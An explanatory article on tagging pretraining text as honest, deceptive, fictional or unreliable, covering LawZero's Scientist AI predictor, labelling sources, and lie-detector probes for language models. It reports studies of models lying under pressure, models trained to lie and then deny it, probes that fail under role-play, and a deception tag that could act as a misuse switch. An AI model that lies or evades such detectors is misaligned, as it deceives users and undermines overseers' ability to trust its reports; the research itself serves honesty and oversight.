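# Conditional Pretraining with Truthfulness and Deception Tags

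## What honesty tags are and where the idea comes from

An honesty tag is a short marker that a developer adds to a language model's training text to label what follows as honest, deceptive, fictional or unreliable. The model learns to predict each kind of text given its tag. When people later use the model, the developer inserts the honest tag before the model writes anything, hoping it will then write as honest writers do. The general method, called conditional pretraining, has been used since at least 2019 to control the subject and tone of a model's writing. Researchers have more recently used it to keep insults and private data out of that writing, but applying it to honesty is still a proposal.

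### Why a model that learns from the web produces falsehoods

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of making such a model. The developer runs a huge body of text through it, much of it from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole text $x$ of $n$ tokens is the product

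$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. Training minimizes the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities.

If 77 of 100 writers finish a sentence one way and 23 finish it another, a model that gives the first ending probability $q$ has a total loss of $-77\log q-23\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q=0.77$. The model therefore does best by matching how often people write each ending, regardless of whether it is true.

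The web contains many falsehoods, including scams, rumours, propaganda and sincere mistakes. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) puts falsehoods first in its list of unwanted things that models learn to imitate. An accompanying forum post of the same title explains that the most likely continuation of a text is often not the one a reader would prefer, so a model that predicts text better may not give better advice. For example, models tend to finish buggy code with more bugs and to agree with opinions the user has just expressed. Some of these faults get worse as models get better at prediction, because they also get better at imitation.

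Longer pretraining also doesn't reliably teach a model to separate truth from plausibility. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt gave examples of obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The model then had to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that goes by what sounds true does badly on these claims. During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between judging by truth and judging by plausibility.

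Developers try to fix these problems in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they score its answers and adjust it towards the ones that score well. Post-training turns a predictor of web text into an assistant, but the assistant can still be dishonest. In 2025, Anthropic assembled questions that its publicly deployed model Claude Sonnet 3.7 often answered dishonestly. Because Anthropic selected the questions for this, they do not measure how often the model lies in ordinary use.

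In 2026, Anthropic investigated why Claude had behaved badly in tests that had it act through software tools, and concluded that gaps in its safety training were largely responsible. Most of that training had consisted of ordinary chat, and in the unfamiliar setting the model fell back on its "pretraining prior", the habits it had learned from web text. The tests covered harmful actions in general, not only lying. Still, if a model falls back on pretraining wherever post-training is thin, what it learned in pretraining matters. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) add in *Alignment Pretraining* that pretraining typically uses most of the computation and data, so tendencies acquired early "may be difficult to overwrite". This possibility is the main reason to address honesty before post-training begins.

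### What a tag does

A tag, also called a control token or control code, is a short marker in the training text that states a property of the text. With the tags written as words in capitals, two tagged documents might look like this:

> HONEST: I took these tablets for six weeks and my knees hurt as much as before. My sister says they helped her.

> DECEPTIVE: I took these tablets for six weeks and my knees stopped hurting. I bought them myself and have no link to the company.

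Suppose the company's marketing manager wrote the second review and has never tried the tablets. The wording doesn't reveal this, so the labeller (the person, rule or model that assigns the tags) needs some information or assumption about the writer. The first review may also contain an error, since the sister could be wrong about her own knees. Speakers are honest when they assert only what they believe, while a statement is truthful when it matches the facts. Honesty and truthfulness usually go together, and the proposal depends on how closely they do.

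Conditional pretraining changes the formula above by one symbol. The model predicts each token given the tag $c$ as well as the preceding words:

$$p(x\mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)$$

Suppose 100 training documents contain the words "The capital of Australia is", and the labeller has tagged 70 of them honest and 30 unreliable. After those words, the documents continue as follows.

| Tag | Canberra | Sydney | Documents | Share saying Canberra |
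|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 68 | 2 | 70 | 97% |
| Unreliable | 9 | 21 | 30 | 30% |
| All, with tags ignored | 77 | 23 | 100 | 77% |

A model trained without the tags learns the bottom row and gives Canberra a probability of 77%. A model trained with them learns the upper two rows separately and gives Canberra 97% under the honest tag. It still trains on the 30 unreliable documents and learns what unreliable writers tend to say about Australia, but it no longer averages those documents into its predictions under the honest tag. The remaining 3% comes from two writers who sincerely believed that the capital is Sydney.

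The example slightly overstates the tag's benefit, because a developer can make a model always choose its most probable token, and then the untagged model also answers Canberra every time. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) uses this same question to show that sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities can yield Melbourne or Perth from a model whose first choice is right. The tag matters more when most documents repeat a falsehood. Suppose 40 honest documents and 60 unreliable ones discuss a popular myth, and 30 of the honest ones and 10 of the unreliable ones are correct. The untagged model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and so prefers the myth, while under the honest tag the right answer gets 75%. But if most of the honest writers believe the myth too, the model will prefer the myth even under the honest tag.

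This kind of counting also works only for questions that the tagged text answers many times. The proposal is worth doing only if the model learns from millions of tagged documents what the honest ones have in common, and applies it to questions for which there is no such count. We can't tell from the counts whether it would.

### From control codes to honesty

The technique is older than its use for safety. Korbak and colleagues cite papers from 2017 onwards. Salesforce researchers later applied it to CTRL, a general-purpose model with 1.63 billion parameters, which they called the largest publicly released language model at the time. The first token of each training sequence was a control code based on the text's source, so the codes took almost no work to assign. Wikipedia articles got one code, Amazon reviews got another, and posts from a subreddit, a topic forum on Reddit, got that forum's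 code. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream in it under the Horror code, while under the Reviews code it wrote that a knife is a tool and that this one does the job well.

Codes could change what the model stated as fact as well as its style. CTRL also treated web addresses as codes, and Keskar and colleagues prompted it with invented CNN addresses for a story about an American president meeting a British prime minister. The model wrote about Bush and Blair when the address contained 2007, Obama and Cameron when it contained 2014, and Trump and May when it contained 2018. None of the pages existed, so the model had learned what the parts of an address imply. The researchers chose which samples to print and gave no success rate, but an honesty tag would need to have this kind of effect.

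The same paper has a warning for anyone who hopes to get honesty tags as cheaply. A model that has learned $p(x\mid c)$ can also run in reverse and rank the codes that best fit a given sentence:

$$p(c\mid x)\propto p(x\mid c)\,p(c)$$

Keskar and colleagues tried this with "Global warming is a lie" and with "Global warming is a real phenomenon". The science subreddit was among the top three sources for both. Competing claims often appear in the same places, and by their account the model learns only which words go with which source, not whether a claim is true. A tag for a respectable source is therefore a poor substitute for a tag that somebody assigned by judging the text.

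In 2023, Korbak and colleagues trained language models on text tagged as good or bad for properties other than honesty. Automatic scorers rated each sentence or line of code for toxicity, personal data or programming style. Later that year a post on the forum LessWrong, *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, proposed extending the method to deceit. ("P(doom)" is forum slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The author assumes that the method will also work for larger models and more abstract traits. If so, the remaining task in making a model unlikely to deceive is to build a good classifier, a program that finds sentences in the training text whose writers are being deceitful or recommending deceit. The author argues that this is easier than catching a clever machine in a lie, because the classifier only has to catch people who wrote in the past and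 cannot adapt to it. The "classifier" approach also looked affordable, since running GPT-4, then the leading model, over the whole training set once would already have cost less than training a model of that size.

When running the model, the developer would set the probability of the token that opens a deceitful passage to zero, so that the model could never begin one. The developer would use the probability just before this intervention as a warning of how close the model came to doing so. The post also suggests tags for anger, criminality, power-seeking, fiction, opinion and the writer's estimated IQ.

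The proposal depends mostly on its opening assumption, which the author thinks is likely but does not test. Deceit is harder to see in a text than an insult, because it depends on what the writer believed. The author also acknowledges that the method would probably not cover a superhuman system that invented new kinds of bad behaviour, and that a skilled attacker could probably still find prompts that get past it.

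Several readers had a different worry, that a model that has learned a precise tag for bad behaviour has a switch that turns the behaviour on. One commenter pointed out that a bug could turn it on, as could someone who stole the model's parameters. Another called it risky but wasn't sure how risky. The author conceded much of this and replied that publishing the parameters of a model with a criminality tag would be unwise. A developer might first distil the model, the author suggested, by training a second model to copy its behaviour with the tag permanently off, though the copy would be bad at writing crime fiction. The author also thought the switch could be useful in closely guarded tests where researchers need bad behaviour on demand.

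A model trained without tags can also write deceptive text, for example when asked for a villain's speech, so the deception tag only makes an existing ability easier to call up reliably. The better the tags work, the more dangerous the deception tag becomes if someone misuses it.

### Two uses, and the missing experiment

The obvious use of the honest tag is in answering users. The developer puts the tag before the model's reply, hidden from the user, and the model writes the way it learned to write after that tag.

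The tag could also help in later training. Reinforcement learning commonly penalizes the model for drifting too far from a fixed earlier version of itself, called the reference model. If the reference is the pretrained model running under the honest tag, the penalty pulls the model towards honest text instead of the average of the web. In the nearest published argument, the forum post that accompanied the paper by Korbak and colleagues suggests that tagged pretraining could reduce the amount of reinforcement learning needed to make a model helpful and harmless, but it does not mention an honest reference model.

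Searches in December 2026 found no published pretraining run that used honesty or deception tags, though a laboratory may have done one privately. Cost is probably one reason. According to the 2023 proposal, only organizations able to train models from scratch could test the idea fully, and it recommended starting with fine-tuning. People have continued to suggest the idea since. In the comments on TurnTrout's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), a reader proposed fine-tuning a small model on gloomy writing about AI and then trying conditional pretraining as a remedy. Other researchers have instead changed which documents a model trains on. RogerDearnaley's *Claude is Now Alignment-Pretrained* (2026) reports that Anthropic trains on fiction in which Claude does the right thing in hard moral situations.

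Two fine-tuning experiments come close to the missing one. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes a model trained on claims about invented chatbots from two named sources, TechNews and BusinessNews. The training data also included demonstrations of how some of the chatbots behaved, which matched TechNews's claims in a set share of cases, up to 100%. When asked about chatbots it had only read about, the model learned to answer as the more reliable source did. The source's name worked like a reliability tag, even though the data had no labels marking which source to trust. This result is encouraging for honesty tags, but the experiment was small and artificial, and its demonstrations gave direct evidence of which source was right, which a pretraining corpus rarely offers.

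In the other experiment, from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), the tag contains a claim and the document after it treats the claim as true. The aim is nearly the opposite of honesty tagging, since the researchers want the model to go along with any claim in the tag, even a false one. If every tagged document had contained a falsehood, the model could have learned to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood, so the researchers mixed in documents with true facts. Any tagging scheme has this problem, because a model can associate a tag with any property the tagged texts share, whether or not the developer intended it.

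## Deciding what each tag means

A developer who wants an honest tag first has to decide whether it means that the writer believed the text or that the text is true. That choice determines whether someone labeling the tablet reviews above has to judge what each reviewer believed or know whether the tablets work.

### Honest is not the same as true

The most common definition of lying requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), so a sincere mistake is not a lie. Deception covers more than lying. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, in a passage quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts true but misleading statements and the deliberate withholding of information as deception.

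Suppose a man advertises a used car. The four cases come out as follows.

| Case | What the seller writes | What happened | Label for honesty | Label for truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and true | "This car has never been in a crash." | It never has, and he has owned it from new. | Honest | True |
| Honest and false (a sincere error) | "This car has never been in a crash." | An earlier owner crashed it and hid the repair. | Honest | False |
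| Deceptive and false | "This car has never been in a crash." | He crashed it last year. | Deceptive | False |
| Deceptive though literally true | "I have never crashed this car." | His son crashed it last year. | Deceptive | True |

The two kinds of label disagree in the second and last rows. The first three advertisements are identical, so the labeller needs to know more than the text, as with the tablet reviews.

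If an honest speaker is defined as one who asserts only what he believes, the father in the last row qualifies, even though he wrote the sentence to mislead. A developer needs a rule that intent to mislead outweighs literal truth. Without it, the model would learn under the honest tag how to mislead people with accurate sentences that a fact-checker would not flag.

Intent can't decide every case either. *Lying and Deception*, an article in a philosophy journal, explains that the standard definition of lying includes an intention to deceive, but that several philosophers now think a person can lie without one. For example, an official might deny a massacre that the whole town saw, expecting nobody to believe him. He isn't trying to deceive the town, but his statement plainly doesn't belong under the honest tag, so it is safer to tag it as deceptive.

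Accuracy and honesty are also different properties in language models. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, asked models factual questions neutrally and then again in situations that gave them a reason to lie, such as writing a press statement. They took a model's consistent answer to the neutral questions as its belief. They counted the model as lying if it contradicted that belief under pressure, and as inaccurate if the belief itself was wrong. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The models date from 2025 or earlier and the pressure was artificial, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

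The honest tag could even make a model contradict what it has learned, since under the tag it repeats myths that most honest writers believe. Even if every label is correct, a model that has learned from medical papers that a popular remedy doesn't work may still recommend it, because most sincere writers would.

### Fiction and unreliable sources

Fiction doesn't fit in the table and needs its own tag, because either of the other two would teach the model something wrong about it. Lying requires a statement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and a novelist who writes that a dragon landed in Kent is neither stating that one did nor reporting a belief. Ren and colleagues left obvious role-play and fictional settings out of their test, since a false sentence there may not be a real attempt to deceive.

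"Unreliable" describes something else again, namely how often a source gets things right. An anonymous rumour may be true, and the person who posted it may be sincere. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, sort sources into three classes:

- Trustworthy sources, such as encyclopedias and respected newspapers, have editors who review factual claims.
- Potentially trustworthy sources, such as forums, blogs and social media, are likely to contain jokes, anecdotes and politically motivated misinformation.
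- Objectively untrustworthy sources are either fictional or completely unattributed, such as fan fiction and anonymous manifestos.

The classes measure how far to rely on a text for facts, so a harmless story and a conspiracy theorist's manifesto are in the same class. That is reasonable for someone researching a report, but it works less well for tagging, because a model asked for a story should not write in the style of a manifesto.

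Ahdritz and Kleiman used the classes to test whether models discount bad sources. In one example, an encyclopedia-style article gives an invented government agency a budget of $11 billion, while a character in a piece of fan fiction remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion. The models could correctly identify which sources were better, and they usually chose the better source when they had both. But when the only relevant document was untrustworthy, every model repeated its claims more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always, even though they were prompted to ignore such sources.

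Each document carried its web address, which works somewhat like a tag, but the models mostly failed to act on it. This shows that a model can recognize a bad source and still repeat its claims. It doesn't show that tagged pretraining would fail, because these models had not trained on reliability tags.

### Five hard cases

A labeller can attach a tag to a whole document, to each sentence, or to each claim. The choice matters little for an encyclopedia article but a great deal for texts that mix several kinds of writing.

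Novels can contain real history. In *War and Peace*, Napoleon occupies Moscow in 1812, which really happened, and Pierre Bezukhov, an invented character, stays behind planning to kill him. A fiction tag on the whole book puts some true history under the wrong tag. This does little harm, because plenty of history books give the same facts under the honest tag. Tagging each sentence works less well, since a single sentence can place Pierre in the real Moscow. Tagging each claim could separate fact from invention, but someone would have to check Tolstoy's history line by line.

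**Satire.** The writer of a spoof news story knows that it is false and expects readers to know it too, so the story is not deceptive. It belongs with fiction, or under a satire tag if the developer adds one. The whole document is the right unit to tag, because a sentence taken out of a spoof often looks like ordinary false news. Satire is easy to mistake for serious writing. Ahdritz and Kleiman recall that Google's AI search summaries once included advice to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks, apparently drawn from joking Reddit posts and articles from the satirical site The Onion. If a website copies a spoof word for word and passes it off as news, the copy is deceptive and needs a different label.

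Suppose a reporter covering a trial writes that the defendant told the jury he was at home all evening, and the defendant was lying. The reporter is honest and the sentence is true, because the defendant did say it. A labeller can tag the document and the sentence correctly as long as they don't mistake the quoted lie for the reporter's own claim. With claim tags, the labeller has to mark the defendant's deceptive claim inside the reporter's honest one.

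Journals retract papers for honest mistakes as well as for fraud, and the text may not change. Before the retraction, a careful labeller would have tagged the paper "honest". Afterwards, "unreliable" is the safest tag for the whole document, unless an investigation has found fraud. The paper may still summarize earlier research accurately, and tags on individual claims could mark that summary as accurate. Developers also need to keep tags up to date, because using an old list of retractions will leave some papers mislabelled.

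A security manual may print, as a warning, a phishing email that criminals wrote to steal passwords. If the whole manual gets one honest tag, the model correctly learns that honest writers sometimes reproduce phishing emails after introducing them as examples, and the tag therefore doesn't rule out phishing text. Tagging the email separately as deceptive gives the model a clearer signal. But a developer who then blocks the deceptive tag, as the 2023 proposal recommends, may end up with a model that can't show a trainee what a phishing email looks like. Tagging each sentence as true or false doesn't work, because instructions such as "Click the link below" are neither.

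Whole-document tags take the least work and let the labeller use the context, which most of these cases need. Sentence tags suited Korbak and colleagues because an insult is usually visible in the sentence that contains it. Dishonesty is often harder to locate, and no single sentence in the car advertisement shows that the seller is being dishonest. Claim tags are the most precise, but some claims are only implied. Saying that the father has never crashed the car implies that nobody has, but there are no words stating this for a labeller to tag. A sensible compromise is one tag per document, with separate tags for long quotations whose purpose differs from the rest.

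### LawZero's alternative

LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio helps to lead, wants to avoid most of these decisions. Its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes a system that learns to distinguish "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true". This is partly meant to stop models from copying people's aims along with their words. Bengio argues in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that people pursuing goals wrote the training text, so a model that imitates it reproduces patterns that carry those goals.

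Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call the design Scientist AI. Its first step, epistemic contextualization, turns all the raw text into two kinds of records. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody has run, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record that a named person or body said something, with the source, place and time. For example, the false claim on the Flat Earth Society's website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes a true record that the Society said so in 2025.

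This handles some of the hard cases. The court report becomes a record that the reporter wrote that the defendant said he was at home. The retracted paper remains a record of what its writers claimed on a certain date, and the retraction becomes another record, so nobody has to go back and change a label.

Tagging still requires some judgement. Each record has to show whether the speaker was making a claim at all, so a person or program must recognize satire. It can also be unclear what counts as a factual observation. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, although it is a conclusion from many studies and not a single measurement or a proof. Bengio and colleagues let the designers give some scientific statements a factual meaning. They specify what contextualization must achieve but leave the algorithm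 for later work, so nobody can yet say how often it would go wrong.

The truth of a claim is a latent variable, which the model never observes and must infer. Whenever a record says that somebody asserted a claim, a component called the Explainer must propose "the claim is true" as one possible reason for the assertion. The model must then assign that reason a probability.

Invented numbers for the knee tablets show how this could work. Let the probability that they help be 50% to begin with. The manufacturer would say they help 95% of the time if they do, and 90% of the time if they don't. An independent tester would report a benefit 60% of the time if they help and 20% if they don't. If both say that the tablets help, and neither copies the other, the odds become

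$$\frac{P(\text{help}\mid\text{both})}{P(\text{no help}\mid\text{both})}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.95}{0.90}\times\frac{0.60}{0.20}\approx 3.2$$

or a probability of about 76%. The manufacturer's word alone would have moved it only from 50% to 51%. Nobody had to decide whether the manufacturer was lying, and the model used its statement anyway, for the little it was worth. In the real design the model would have to learn these rates from the data.

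### A probability instead of a reply

The central component, the Predictor, does not write text. A user gives it a statement and it returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's example is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an answer of 0.05. In symbols, for a statement $y$, some context $x$ and a dataset $D_n$ of $n$ records, training pushes the Predictor $Q$ towards

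$$Q(y\mid x)\approx P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

where $P_0$ is the probability before seeing the data. The right-hand side is the Bayesian posterior, the probability a perfect reasoner would reach from that starting point and that evidence.

An ordinary language model predicts the next words, and the honest tag only changes whose words it predicts, so the model still favours a myth that most honest writers repeat. A Predictor tries to estimate whether the claim itself is true, so it could give the myth a low probability if it had inferred that those writers were copying one another.

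Bengio and colleagues use "honest" in their own sense. They call the Predictor honest, even when it is wrong, if its answers depend only on its starting assumptions, design and data, and never on the effects those answers might have.

It can reach an answer directly, or by averaging over possible explanations that the Explainer proposes. The two routes should agree:

$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z)$$

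Here $z$ might be whether a news source is careful or careless. LawZero's training would penalize disagreement between the two sides. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether the two sides already agree in current language models, which have had no such training. He gave seven models short sets of records, such as a source's past successes and failures, and asked for each part of the equation in a separate conversation. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two sides differed by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which remained when he reworded the questions.

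So the best ordinary models already come close to one property that LawZero wants to train for, at least on small puzzles with all the evidence in the prompt. Weighing millions of conflicting documents during training is much harder. A model can also be consistently wrong. But in every model, the less consistent answers tended to be less accurate, so checking consistency could help find bad answers when nobody knows the right one.

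### What the safety argument assumes

An accurate Predictor might still be dangerous if it chose its answers to steer events. LawZero gives the example of a footballer predicting his team's result at the World Cup, who can make sure he is right by predicting a loss and then playing badly. To remove this incentive, the training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it never rewards or selects a Predictor because of what its answers would cause. The Predictor can still forecast consequences when asked.

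A separate program then decides whether to release each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and if it isn't, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the risk too much. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would lead to harm, so the program withholds it.

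The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would cause too much extra harm even with this check in place. Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors into bands by their training loss, a measure of how far they are from the ideal posterior. They then show that, at every step of training,

$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

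$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by at most 50, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 20,000.

The proof averages over the bands in a few lines, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the two quantities are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If each mistake had a 1% chance and was independent of the others, the probability of making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

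Real mistakes are often not independent. A network that had failed to learn that a certain kind of flattery harms people could make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason. Bengio and colleagues say that their number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors barely affect the loss. Neither quantity can be calculated directly in practice. Experiments could prove that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is too large, but they could not show on their own that it is small.

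The argument also assumes that nobody selected the data to steer the system, and that the ideal posterior is safe to use with the check in place. Even the ideal posterior won't detect a hazard that the data contain no sign of. For the answers to be accurate, "X is true" must also come to mean that X is true, even on subjects where the training data contain almost nothing but people's claims. Bengio and colleagues expect this because one fact can explain what many different people say, and they propose tests, such as comparing the Predictor's answers to "X is true" and "someone said X". The honest tag faces much the same difficulty on questions that no labeller could settle.

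The safety bound depends more on how the Predictor is trained than on what the records look like. If a developer adopted the two kinds of record but then rewarded the model for pleasing users, the argument for the bound would no longer apply.

### Choosing between them

Simple tags have a large practical advantage because a developer can run a classifier over an existing corpus, insert the tags and train as usual. The resulting model still writes text, which people want from an assistant. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) similarly describes a model whose training text carries notes on facts, reasoning and the writer's intent, from pretraining through to reinforcement learning. LawZero's Predictor, by contrast, needs a different training objective and a contextualizer that doesn't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues don't want it to start from an existing language model, though they say that fine-tuning one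 with their method could provide useful evidence. Simple tags can also be useful when some of them are wrong, though how many errors are acceptable is a separate question.

LawZero's scheme is stronger where the truth is disputed. When two governments blame each other for starting a war, a labeller who tags one side's statements honest and the other's deceptive has taken a side, and the model learns that judgement as if it were a property of the text. If the dataset records only who said what and when, later evidence can still count against either government's account. Labellers also don't have to agree on who started the war or guess what a minister privately believed.

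Simple tags are the better choice for a developer who wants to try something now, but not every document should have to be labeled honest or deceptive. Those labels can go on texts with good evidence of what the writer believed, such as a confession or a finding of fraud. A disputed statement can carry only its source and date, which are the most useful part of LawZero's records and don't require the rest of its design.

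## Labelling the text, and what labelling errors do

Few texts come with a confession or a finding of fraud, so the labeller has to judge most of a pretraining corpus from clues. The table lists the five main ways developers can get labels, the evidence each one uses, and how each would handle the marketing manager's tablet review.

| Method | What the labeller looks at | The marketing manager's review |
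|---|---|---|
| Source and genre | Where the text appeared | Gets the same tag as every other review on the site |
| Fact-checking records | A professional's verdict on the claim | Almost certainly has no record |
| Model classifier | The words, and what the model knows about the subject | Reads like a sincere review |
| Lie detector | The internal state of a model as it writes | Doesn't apply, because a person wrote it |
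| Generated pairs | The instructions the developer gave the writer | Gets the right tag, but only if the developer ordered the fake |

### Ratings and fact-checks

The easiest clue to use is the source, which experts may have rated already. NewsGuard's experts score news sites from 0 to 100 on criteria such as transparency and error correction, and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) publishes similar ratings. These lists leave out most of the web. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) found that NewsGuard's ratings covered only 16% of Bluesky posts with links, and MBFC's covered 13.6%. Coverage is probably lower for a pretraining corpus, which includes shops, forums and personal pages that news raters don't rate.

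A rating also applies to everything a source publishes. In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score the reliability of web text. They list as a weakness that their labels give every BBC article the same score, 0.9 out of 1. The problem is worse on a review site, because one rating covers both the fake reviews and the real ones. Ratings therefore suit the "unreliable" tag better than the "deceptive" one.

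Fact-checkers judge single claims, which is more precise but very slow. For *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected the archive of the American fact-checking site PolitiFact from 2007 to October 2024 and got 24,611 usable claims, a tiny fraction of what a language model trains on. PolitiFact's six verdicts, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", also rate whether a claim is true rather than whether the speaker meant to deceive, so a senator who misremembers a figure can get the same verdict as one who invents it.

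A model might extend these records to claims that nobody has checked. DeVerna and colleagues tested this by asking 15 models for PolitiFact's verdict on more than 6,000 claims. They scored the answers with macro F1, which gives the six verdicts equal weight and reaches 1 when every answer is right. Standard models working from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3, and versions that reason before answering scored 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's models with search rarely cited sources and scored lower than the versions without it.

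GPT-4o got the best score, 0.90, when the researchers gave it summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was nearly always among those supplied, so the result mostly shows that a model can look up an existing verdict. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones probably know more, but a labeller will still find no fact-check for most of what people write.

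### Classifiers

A model can read any text, so a classifier could label the whole corpus. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, showed three models the homepages of 2,302 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. The models flagged 85–97% of the sites that NewsGuard rates unreliable. They made more errors on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 33% of them. The models' ratings matched those of MBFC's experts more than 90% of the time on sites of high or low credibility. On sites of middling credibility, the models differed from each other. GPT-4o mini rated 75% of these sites unreliable, and Gemini 1.5 Flash about half.

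Other comparisons with expert ratings give very different numbers. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) cites a rank correlation of 0.54 between ChatGPT's ratings and the experts', where 1 means an identical ranking. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports 0.88 for a model that also processes images, but from only eight news brands, so the plausible range runs from 0.26 to 1. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, found that larger models more often declined to rate an outlet because they lacked information about it. This is useful for labelling, because a developer can leave a doubtful text untagged.

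The cues a classifier uses also matter. *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, from Sapienza University of Rome, reports an experiment in which models relied on structural features and on words associated with reputation or ideology. Such cues often work on news sites but work badly on a skilled liar, who chooses words that people associate with honesty.

Training a special classifier requires accurate training labels, which are also difficult to get. Chandra and colleagues had mostly reliable articles, so they made worse ones by damaging good ones, and multiplied each damaged article's score by an estimate of how much information remained. Swapping words for their opposites multiplied the score by 0.40, which is sensible because it makes true statements false. Reducing words to their stems multiplied it by 0.62, so a BBC article would fall from 0.90 to 0.56 even though none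 of its claims had become false.

Chandra and colleagues' classifier sorted claims from four outside collections into reliable and unreliable with 71–82% accuracy, beating the methods they compared it with. They defend its penalty for bad writing by arguing that bad writing goes with unreliable content on the web. Using the same penalty to assign honesty tags is dangerous, because the marketing manager probably writes better than the customer with sore knees.

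### Lie detectors and generated pairs

Lie detectors for language models use more than the text itself. Many are probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. Human-written text doesn't come with activations from its writer. A developer could run the text through a model and probe that model's activations, but the probe would at best show whether the model represents the statement as true, not whether the writer believed it. Lie detectors are therefore mainly useful on text that the developer's own models write.

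Lie detectors are unreliable even there. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, where guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors that use activations or token probabilities had medians of 0.81–0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie. On 13 models the researchers trained to lie, the medians fell to 0.50–0.65. One of those models treated the user as a woman, using feminine forms when translating her words into French, but denied knowing her gender when asked. A fourth detector, which read the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their lies.

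Cooney and colleagues also rechecked an earlier probe that had reportedly detected at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. After they corrected how its released code set the threshold, it detected 73%.

Role-play causes a different failure. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions as characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when the true answers were given under an ordinary prompt and the false ones under a character prompt, but a probe could score well on this test by detecting which prompt was used. When both answers were given under the same character prompt, a probe designed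 by Cooney and colleagues fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which means it usually ranked the false answer higher.

Many of the probes had learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions. In one test, the model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the choices were a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes usually scored the wrong answer in square brackets higher.

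Von Klinski and colleagues count a false statement made in character as a lie because it can still mislead a user. A developer with a fiction tag needs the opposite rule, because a probe that scored perfectly on the researchers' test would tag a flat-earther's speech in a play as deceptive.

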